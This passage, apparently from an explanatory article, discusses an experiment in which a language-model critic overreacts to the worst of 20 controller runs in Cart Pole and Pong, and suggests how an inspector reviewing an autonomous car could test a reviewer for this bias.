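The critic may also have mentioned the worst run in many successful revisions, so the 76.6% figure alone does not show that the worst run caused the bad ones. Better evidence comes from a version that showed the critic only the median run and statistics on all 20, and told it to leave a controller that already works well almost unchanged. The share of harmful revisions fell from 30.4% to 13.7% in Cart Pole and from 32.3% to 12.4% in Pong. Because this version changed several things at once, the drop cannot be attributed to hiding the worst run alone. The experiments also used a fairly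 small model, with 20 billion parameters, and stronger models may be less prone to the bias.

An inspector should not copy this remedy completely. Abu Hara and colleagues wanted the highest average score, and a rare bad run has little effect on that. For someone approving a car, the one bad run in 20 may be the most important thing in the report. The reviewer, whether a person or a language model, should see the failure, how often it occurred, how much harm it did and what a typical run looks like.

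The inspector can check for the bias by having a language model review the same agent with the same statistics, once with the worst clip and once without it. Repeating each version a few times will show how much the verdict varies between identical reviews. If adding the clip turns approvals into rejections, the inspector should check whether it shows a kind of harm that the statistics did not describe. That would be a good reason to reject the agent, but a vivid example of a failure already included in the statistics would not.
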